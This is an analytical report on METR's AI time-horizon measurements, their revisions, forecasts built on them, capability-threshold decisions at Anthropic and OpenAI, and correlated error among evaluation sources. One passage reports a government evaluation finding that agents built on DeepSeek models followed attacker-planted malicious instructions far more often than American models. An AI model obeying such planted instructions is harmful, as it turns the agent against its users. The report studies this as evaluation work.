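In the second row, giving a model credit for tasks it failed shortens its 50% horizon, which is counterintuitive. The reason is again the slope. The curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. A few such failures are so improbable under a steep curve that a flatter one fits better, and this lengthens the 50% horizon. When those failures are counted as successes, the curve can be steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubles to over two hours.

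METR tried about a dozen other curves, some of which allowed for more careless mistakes on easy tasks. It left out one family of tasks at a time and tested how well each curve predicted the results on that family. The version with one slope shared by all models predicted best, which is some reason to prefer its estimate of 8 hours 20 minutes to the published figure.

About 15% of the suite (34 tasks) is public. Leaving out those tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, but usually changed other models' horizons by only 5–10%. This result depends on a handful of tasks. The public tasks include all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 passed three of the five in 100%, 100% and 86% of its attempts, whereas Opus 4.5 had never passed one of those three and had passed the other two a quarter of the time.

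METR suspects that the gap mostly shows how much a few tasks can move a horizon. That seems right, though it is worrying for a measure with so few long tasks. Contamination would be the more obvious explanation, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that involve making a program faster or more accurate.

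Errors in the human times may be the most serious problem. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the staff estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are there partly because someone overestimated their length, which makes the strongest models' horizons too long.

To estimate how much error in the human times affected the horizons, METR added more error, watched how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to a dataset with no error. This suggested that removing the error would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. The method is shaky, and METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%. A cruder test, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

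Nearly all of these changes would lower the newest models' 50% horizons. METR notes that reasonable choices generally stay inside its confidence intervals. The interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, was wide enough to include 5 hours 20 minutes, but only just. An interval that extends well above and below the estimate gives a poor idea of the risk when most of the known problems push the estimate in the same direction.

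### The November 2026 suite

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described version 1.1 as nearly saturated, with few tasks left that models could not complete. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. None of the tasks in version 1.1 takes a person more than 30 hours, so if a model passes most of them, the data put almost no upper limit on its estimated time horizon.

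*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports results from a new set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures, taken from the news site The Information: models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

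That is about 110 days, which falls between version 1.1's figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. It does not show that either figure was wrong, because the tasks and models have changed again.

Longer tasks supply the missing upper end, but their human times are harder to check. Paying several experts to spend a week or more on each task is expensive, and many of them would fail or give up. Suppose METR overestimated the human times for its longest tasks by a factor of two, and only the newest models' time horizons depend on those tasks. Those horizons would then be overstated by one doubling. A doubling time of 3.6 months means 6.7 doublings in two years. If one of them is an error, the true doubling time is 4.2 months.

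The suite also includes tasks that a program cannot easily grade, and the models did much worse on them. In one task they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A horizon of a working week therefore applies to well-defined technical tasks with a clear test of success. Horizons vary widely even among these tasks. In earlier work, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight.

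### What a revision does to a forecast

Forecasters often use the trend to ask when AI will be able to do a month of human work. METR counts a month as 167 working hours. Starting from the 320 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 × 60 / 320) ≈ 4.97.

Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait.

| Trend | Doubling time | Wait from November 2025 | Date reached |
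|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, both versions | 196 days | about 970 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023, version 1.0 | 165 days | about 820 days | February 2028 |
| Since 2023, version 1.1 | 131 days | about 650 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024, version 1.1 | 89 days | about 440 days | February 2027 |

The January revision of the trend since 2023 brings the forecast date forward by about 170 days. The March fix lowered the starting level by at most 20%, which delays the date by only log₂(1/0.8) × 131 ≈ 42 days. Even a 40% cut would delay it by only 97 days. The gap between the two effects is larger in longer forecasts. For a time horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, using a doubling time of 131 days instead of 165 brings the date forward by 290 days, while a 20% cut still delays it by 42.

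The choice of starting year matters at least as much as either revision. Switching from the trend since 2023 to the trend since 2024 gains another 210 days without any change in the data. A longer period averages out more noise, but a shorter one responds faster if progress has sped up.

An error in the level can also affect the slope if it applies only to the newest models. A line from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.6, released 35 months later, at 12 hours, gives a doubling time of about 139 days. Using the private-task figure of 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6 gives 153 days. A 40% cut in one horizon lengthens the doubling time by only about 10% because the horizon grew 200-fold between the two models. METR considers the slope, not any one model's horizon, the most important result of its original paper. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*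 (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside check, also found the doubling time much steadier than the horizons.

The time horizon is therefore fairly good for rough forecasts but poor for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. A company that had promised new safeguards at an eight-hour horizon would have had to apply them to Opus 4.6 under the published method, but not if it had estimated the horizon from private tasks alone.

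### Forecasts that changed

The best-documented change of mind came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes her 14 January forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. On 5 March she raised the forecast to more than 100 hours.

Cotra gives a new model as the reason, not the revised data. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with a time horizon of about 12 hours, halfway to the year-end forecast after little more than a month. The post used METR's corrected figure, published two days earlier. The uncorrected figure, roughly 14 hours, would have supported the same conclusion slightly more strongly.

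But the January revision alone would have been enough to require a new forecast. If Opus 4.5's revised time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 doubles every 131 days, it reaches about 45 hours by the end of 2026, which is above the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast. The model's old time horizon and the old doubling time of 165 days give 26 hours, close to Cotra's median. Cotra made the forecast two weeks before METR released version 1.1.

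A forecast from August 2025 relied on a figure that METR later changed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) considered whether AI progress that year had been as fast as some arguments had suggested, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5's horizon had just been measured at a little over two hours, and he concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster. Version 1.1 raises GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes. That is still far below eight hours, so his main comparison still holds. But at the 135-day doubling time he gave for 2025, the revision moves GPT-5 almost three months further along the trend.

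Most of the jump in METR's growth estimate from about 3.3-fold to tenfold a year comes from starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2019. Version 1.0 already had a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, which is tenfold growth a year. Version 1.1's figure for the same period is about 17-fold a year. Some readers gave the revision too much credit. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, for example, contrasts the old 3.3-fold estimate with the faster trend since 2024 and treats the new version as confirmation of what had been speculative.

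The AI Futures Project also shortened its forecasts sharply in November 2026, but *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's separate estimate of how fast Anthropic is making progress, not a revised time horizon.

### Copies that kept the old numbers

Many pages that reuse METR's figures still show some or all of the old ones. *METR Time Horizons and External Capability Evaluation*, a course page, gives the new doubling time of 130.8 days but still lists Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 14 hours, the figure from before the March fix. It dates that figure to January 2026, although METR first published a horizon for the model on 20 February. It also lists 71 RE-Bench tasks, but version 1.1 has five.

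*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2 April 2026) has the opposite combination, giving the corrected 12 hours for Opus 4.6 alongside the seven-month doubling time and 170 tasks of the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A reader would reasonably assume the 12 hours came from those 170 tasks. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) and the directory page *METR chart AI models doubling task length every seven months* also give the seven-month figure, which is still correct for the period since 2019.

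The old trend does more harm when it is used for projections. *AI Doubling Rate*, another course page, starts from five hours in November 2025 and doubles the figure every seven months, reaching 40 hours in August 2027 and 160 hours in October 2028. On METR's new suite, leading models reached about 40 hours, a working week, in November 2026, nine months ahead of that schedule. The page offers its projection as a basis for business strategy. A manager who followed it would have expected a horizon of about 16 hours by then, less than half the measured figure.

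Newer coverage errs in the other direction. Newsroom America and Faisal write that METR's original chart had a doubling time of about four months. The original figure was seven months, and four is close to version 1.1's trend since 2023. Someone who compares four months with the latest figure of 3.6 months would conclude that the pace has barely changed since METR's first paper.

The FAQ on METR's own page of current measurements also still gives GPT-5 a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, the version 1.0 figure, although a chart on the same page uses version 1.1. The page's dated list of updates records the March correction but does not give the old and new horizons for each model. METR publishes the data for both versions, so readers can usually tell from the number which version a forecast used. For GPT-5, 138 minutes is the version 1.0 figure, and 214 minutes is the version 1.1 figure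 from before the March correction.

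## Which decisions used capability measurements, and would corrected figures have changed them?

An error in a figure changes a decision only if the correct figure would have led to a different one. Four questions help to establish that:

1. Did the document that records the decision use the figure?
2. How close was the figure to the point where the decision flips?
3. What other evidence did the decision-makers have?
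4. Could they reverse the decision later?

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows why the third question matters. Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey sample was too small and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. But METR's own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. METR therefore accepted the conclusion but called Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

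The table applies the test to four other cases.

| Case | Figure in the decision document? | Distance from flipping | Other evidence | Reversible? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic declares its AI research threshold met | None given | Estimates of 1.9 and 1.97, threshold of 2 | Private forecasts and research data | Yes | Cannot be known |
| OpenAI's risk ratings | Yes, SWE-bench Verified scores | No published cut-off | Other coding and research tests | Not for downloadable models | Robust for o3-mini, probably for GPT-5 |
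| US policy towards Chinese models | In official warnings, but early bans came first | No cut-off | Data security, censorship | Yes | Early bans robust; later policy cannot be known |
| Policy influenced by AI Futures forecasts | No such document known | No cut-off | Unknown | Depends on the policy | Cannot be known |

### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links safety measures to what its models can do. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have brought before. AI must plausibly account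 for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

Anthropic adapted the ECI to measure the pace. According to the notes page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version, the AECI, covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Anthropic splits the trend in scores at a chosen model, fits a straight line to each part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

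An error that stretches the whole scale by 10% changes both slopes equally, so their ratio stays the same, but an error that affects only the newest models distorts it. If benchmarks have a hidden ceiling, for example, the newest scores are too low and the ratio understates the acceleration.

The choice of where to split the trend can matter even more. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives three results from Claude Mythos Preview's system card, the safety document that its developer published with the model.

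| Trend split at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Of the three ratios, one is at the policy's factor of two, one is below it and one is far above it. But Anthropic attributed the faster pace to advances by human researchers, so a corrected ratio alone would not have met the threshold.

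By August, the estimate of how much AI sped up work mattered more. Anthropic's public risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered a true figure above two plausible. METR read both versions and calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private one. If that result was too low by about 1.5%, the true speed-up was a factor of two.

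METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. A small correction could therefore have reversed the August position, but only if Anthropic also accepted that AI was responsible for enough of the speed-up.

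METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

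When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The first explanation would make the 1.9 too high. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and progress had otherwise kept its old pace.

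The baseline is another weak point. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with, among other things, the fastest extended progress the company made without much help from AI. METR's baseline period began about six months before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since those models appeared, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. If Anthropic's models had followed that pattern, their average pace over METR's 19-month baseline would have been roughly

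(6 × 6 + 13 × 14) / 19 ≈ 11.5 points a year.

Using 14 as the baseline instead would lower the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.6. This illustration is rough because Anthropic's models had their own release dates and scores, but it shows that the definition of normal progress can matter as much as the data.

The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. The fourth, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. METR likewise limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

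The evidence that AI caused the acceleration is stronger than the exact ratio suggests. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026, or roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Even half that share would arguably be the "substantial part" that the policy requires.

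Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The filing contains no acceleration figure. The company wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where research is heading.

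Anthropic redacted the forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot tell how much the decision depended on the AECI. Days earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, although she had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version. If she is right, Anthropic did not need the forecasts. But if the true ratio is nearer 1.4, the decision depends heavily on them, and forecasts that start from an inflated trend would also be too high.

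The decision is at least easy to reverse, and Anthropic says it is still assessing the data. Its plans for this stage include recording critical AI development work, watching for threats from both staff and AI systems, and testing models' alignment more systematically. Declaring the threshold met too early uses money and staff time, whereas declaring it too late leaves AI systems doing important research without those safeguards. With estimates this close to two, acting early is reasonable even if the best guess is slightly below two.

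### OpenAI's risk ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into categories and requires stronger safeguards as a model's rating rises. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI wrote that evaluations inform decisions under the framework and that flawed ones can misrepresent safety cases (arguments that a system is safe enough to use). OpenAI did not name a rating that a flawed benchmark had affected.

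SWE-bench Verified counted towards at least one decision, OpenAI's rating of o3-mini as "medium" for model autonomy. When OpenAI introduced the benchmark in 2024, it described autonomous software engineering as a key part of the medium level. The January 2025 system card for o3-mini, the first model OpenAI rated medium in that category, lists the benchmark among the autonomy tests, with a score of 61%.

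Correcting for overly strict tests would have raised the score. If o3-mini passed none of the 82 tasks later confirmed as flawed, it solved about 73% of the rest. That supports a medium rating more strongly, but it would not have justified "high", which also required a model to be good at real machine-learning research. o3-mini did badly on OpenAI's separate tests of that ability. Contamination may have inflated the score, but the framework allowed OpenAI to release models rated low or medium, so neither correction would have changed the release decision.

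It is harder to tell whether corrected figures would have changed the decision on GPT-5. By then OpenAI had replaced the autonomy category with one for AI self-improvement, in which "high" means roughly that a model helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. OpenAI again used SWE-bench Verified as one of its tests and concluded that GPT-5 was below that level. A score that is too low is more dangerous here, because it makes the model look safer. GPT-5's published score of 74.9% could mean that it solved about 90% of the sound tasks.

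Still, the rating would probably have stayed the same, because fixing known bugs is much easier than doing a research engineer's job, and OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on reproducing research papers and its own engineers' code changes. Nobody outside the company can show this, because OpenAI has not published a benchmark score at which the rating changes.

If OpenAI finds that it underestimated a model's capabilities, it can usually add safeguards or restrict access. It cannot do this for its gpt-oss models, which it released for download in August 2025 after tests that included SWE-bench Verified. Evaluation errors therefore matter more for such releases, even when their scores are no closer to a threshold.

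### US policy towards Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the government. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better, especially at software engineering and cyber tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the evaluation in a warning against relying on foreign AI.

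CAISI ran the tests itself, so mistakes in Epoch's copies of other people's scores did not affect its results. But some of the benchmarks it used, including GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, are also on Epoch's hub, and broken tasks in them would affect CAISI's results too. Tasks that no model can pass shrink the measured gap between models, so fixing them would widen the American lead. Correcting for contamination would also widen it if, as Epoch suspects, developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks.

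Lutnick's warning also had support that did not depend on these capability scores and so is unaffected by errors in SWE-bench. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker as agents built on the American models tested.

Several restrictions came before the evaluation and before Epoch launched the ECI. Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, and in February members of Congress introduced a bill to ban it from federal devices. The main concern was that the Chinese government could obtain users' data, so these decisions would have been the same whether DeepSeek was three months or twelve months behind American companies.

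Epoch later used the ECI to estimate that Chinese models had been about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. At 14 ECI points a year, each point corresponds to 26 days, so a two-point error in the relative position of the leading models would change the estimated gap by 52 days, or about a quarter. Claude Fable 5.1's score changed by at least two points between two publications.

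It is not publicly known whether that estimate affected any decision on export controls or Chinese models. It is also unclear which policy a correction would favor, because someone who supports chip export controls can cite a large gap as proof that the controls work or a small one as proof that they need to be stricter.

### Forecasts that policymakers read

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. Vice President JD Vance said the following month that he had read it. The forecast behind the scenario used two methods, both based on METR's work. One extended METR's time-horizon trend, and the other started from an estimate of when models would reach the top scores on METR's RE-Bench tasks. The forecasters then added their own estimates of how much harder real research is.

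How far an error in METR's data would move such a forecast depends on the assumed curve. One version of the time-horizon method made each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings then take

T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months.

With T = 4, ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40 at a constant pace. If METR had overstated the starting horizon by a factor of two, the forecast would need an eleventh doubling, which would add only 1.4 months because the last doublings are so quick. Shortening T by a fifth, about as much as METR's January 2026 revision shortened the doubling time since 2023, would bring the date forward by more than five months.

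In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox similarly advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve and not worry about whether a model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours. This is sensible for long-range planning, as long as they remember that METR has revised the slope too. The assumption that doublings will keep getting faster matters even more, and correcting existing data can't show whether it is true.

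The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in November 2026, drawing mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Like that assessment, the forecasts rely on the AECI and on redacted evidence. Mowshowitz reports that the assessment led many people to shorten their timelines, though he thinks they should have done so earlier.

Cotra's analysis shows how much an error in the measured acceleration could affect a forecast. She treats capabilities as the product of training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve by more than the overall speed-up. Let a be the acceleration in capabilities and r the old growth rate of compute divided by that of algorithms, both on a logarithmic scale. Algorithmic progress must then speed up by a factor of

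a + (a − 1) × r.

Cotra's estimate that algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress corresponds to an r between 0.5 and 1. She assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments contribute equally to better algorithms, so if computing power stays the same, the speed-up in researchers' work must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms.

| METR's estimate of acceleration | Speed-up in algorithms | Implied speed-up in researchers' work |
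|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.6–1.8 | 2.6–3.2 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.4–2.8 | 5.5–7.8 |
| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 3.7–4.6 | 14–21 |

The highest acceleration in the table is twice the lowest, but the highest implied speed-up in researchers' work is five to seven times the lowest. Cotra's best guess is a speed-up of about 10, because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. She notes that this is close to the roughly 12 that Anthropic's staff gave in informal polls, which METR considers very loose evidence. Speed-ups of 3 and 20 would lead to very different forecasts of when AI will automate research, and much of the evidence that could narrow the range is still confidential.

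## When several sources agree, how much independent evidence is there?

The AI Futures Project based its shorter forecasts mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Their agreement therefore added little evidence about the pace of progress, though readers could easily mistake it for two groups reaching the same conclusion independently. Most cases are harder to judge, because the sources share only some of their data or methods.

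Correlated error is error that two or more sources share, so averaging or comparing them does not remove it. If two testing organisations both overestimate how long programmers need for a task, their errors are correlated, even if only one ministry reads the results. Monoculture is when many decision-makers rely on the same data or method and so can fail together. Ten ministries relying on a single testing organisation would be a monoculture, even if that organisation's errors are unrelated to anyone else's.

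### The effective number of sources

Suppose that n sources estimate the same quantity. Their errors average zero and have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two sources have a correlation of ρ. The average of the n estimates then has a variance of

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

The average of m independent sources has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would be equally informative:

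m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five sources whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.8 are worth 5/4.2, or about 1.2 independent ones. As the number of sources n grows, the equivalent number of independent sources m approaches 1/ρ, so adding more sources with the same correlation can't raise it above 1.25. This is because each error can be treated as the sum of a common part with variance ρσ² and an individual part with variance (1 − ρ)σ², and averaging shrinks only the individual parts.

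| Error correlation ρ | 2 sources | 5 sources | 10 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The result comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which found the upper limits remarkably low. The result assumes that the sources are equally precise. If one source's typical error is twice the other's and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, the best weighted average gives the less precise source zero weight.

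The correlation between the sources' errors, ρ, is difficult to find. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but this is a correlation between results, so using it as ρ in the formula would be a mistake. Two perfect benchmarks of the same ability would rank models identically and have no errors. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) gives a similar warning about cross-validation, in which researchers test a model on several parts of one dataset.

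Measuring the error correlation, ρ, requires knowing the right answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used known answers to measure it for AI models that judge which of two responses is better. The main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. Their average error correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

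Even unanimous agreement can mislead. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all 14 are wrong together about once in 20 million questions. In simulations with a correlation of 0.2 between advisers in the hidden variable that determines whether each is right, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and with a correlation of 0.5, once in 66. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) found that agreement among human experts did not predict how well their panel performed.

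### Separate teams can make the same mistakes

Engineers have tried to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and letting the programs vote on the result. The method works best if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a 1984 test of whether they do. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

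Every program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 times, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of those cases too. If those two had failed independently, they would be expected to share less than one failure.

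Some of the shared mistakes were geometric. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They caution that their result comes from one small program and may not apply to others. They add that voting can still improve reliability, though by less than if the errors were independent. Some advocates of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

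The experiment suggests that organisational independence does not guarantee statistical independence. Two benchmark teams with different staff, funders and offices can still both write tests that accept only one way of fixing a bug.

Shared information has a similar effect. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled experts who each weigh several pieces of information, and found that the correlation between those pieces was central to how far the experts agreed. They cite studies with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 between experts in medicine, economics and sports forecasting. They also describe an earlier result that an additional expert is worth more if their views differ from the group's, so the expert with the best individual record is not always the best one to add.

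### What monoculture does to decisions

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can make decisions worse even when nothing unusual happens. The usual worry is that a shared source will fail and harm everyone who relies on it. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates independently or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

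Under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, yet both would do better on average if neither used it. When both use it, the second firm hires the candidate the algorithm ranked second. Both firms also pass over anyone the algorithm underrates, whereas an independent ranking would give that person another chance.

The loss is small in the paper's numerical examples. In one example with three candidates, the hires are worth about 4% less, and in another with three firms, the average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and under some conditions it helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it studies.

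Some of the model's assumptions hold for AI evaluation data. Many bodies can use the same source, and it is usually more accurate than anything they could produce alone. The model also assumes that everyone has an independent alternative, which fits less well because a small ministry without Epoch's data would often have no estimate at all. The assumption that a hired candidate leaves the pool mostly fails, since one government's use of a time horizon does not stop another from using it.

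That last assumption does hold when organisations divide scarce attention. Suppose five testing institutes can each examine one new model and, to avoid duplicating work, take the top five in the ECI ranking. If the ECI underrates a dangerous model and places it outside the top five, none of them will examine it. An institute with its own ranking might have picked it.

For most uses of evaluation data, failing together is a bigger problem than making more mistakes on average. Suppose ten regulators must each decide whether a model needs safeguards. Each is wrong 10% of the time using its own independent evidence, and 5% of the time using a better source that all ten share. Sharing halves the average number of mistakes, from 1 to 0.5, but it also means that all ten are wrong together in 5% of cases, which would almost never happen with independent evidence. If the regulators deal with separate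 harms, the shared source is better. If they all face the same model and one regulator that spots a danger can warn the others, independent evidence may be much safer, even though each regulator makes more mistakes.

### Did METR's data confirm the 2024 acceleration?

Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% from April 2024, and called this consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon from October 2024. For the ECI, Epoch fitted two straight lines to the 17 models that had raised the record between December 2021 and December 2025, joined at the date that gave the best fit. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a factor of 1.85, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1.

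METR's factor of 1.4 is inside that interval, so the sizes are compatible. The dates match less well. Epoch's 90% interval for the start of the ECI's acceleration runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which excludes METR's date of October 2024, although that date must be uncertain too.

The table lists the main ways in which AI sources can share errors, and applies them to this case.

| What sources may share | How it can mislead | The ECI and METR's horizon |
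|---|---|---|
| Data | One mistake reaches both results | METR's tasks and human times are its own, but its results may feed into the ECI |
| Type of task | Both miss the same abilities | Mostly tasks with checkable answers; the ECI covers more subjects |
| Method | One wrong assumption affects both | Similar S-shaped curves; the same kind of trend analysis |
| AI models as graders | Graders have the same blind spots | Probably minor, since programs or fixed answers can score most tasks |
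| Funders | Both neglect questions the funder does not ask | Google DeepMind supported the research behind the ECI; METR funds another Epoch benchmark |
| Benchmarks that developers train towards | Scores rise faster than ability | Likely for both |

It is unclear whether the ECI includes METR's time horizons. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* includes them in its comparison and describes the benchmarks it compares as inputs to the ECI. If the time horizons are among those inputs, the ECI agrees with METR's results partly because it contains them. The effect would be small, because the index draws on about 40 benchmarks.

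The two analyses also cover many of the same models. About 26 of the 33 models in the METR data that Epoch used also have an ECI score. GPT-4, o1, o3 and GPT-5, all from OpenAI, each set a new record on both measures. A fair comparison needs this overlap, but it also means that any accident of release timing affects both trends. If OpenAI had released o1 six months later, both trend lines would have changed.

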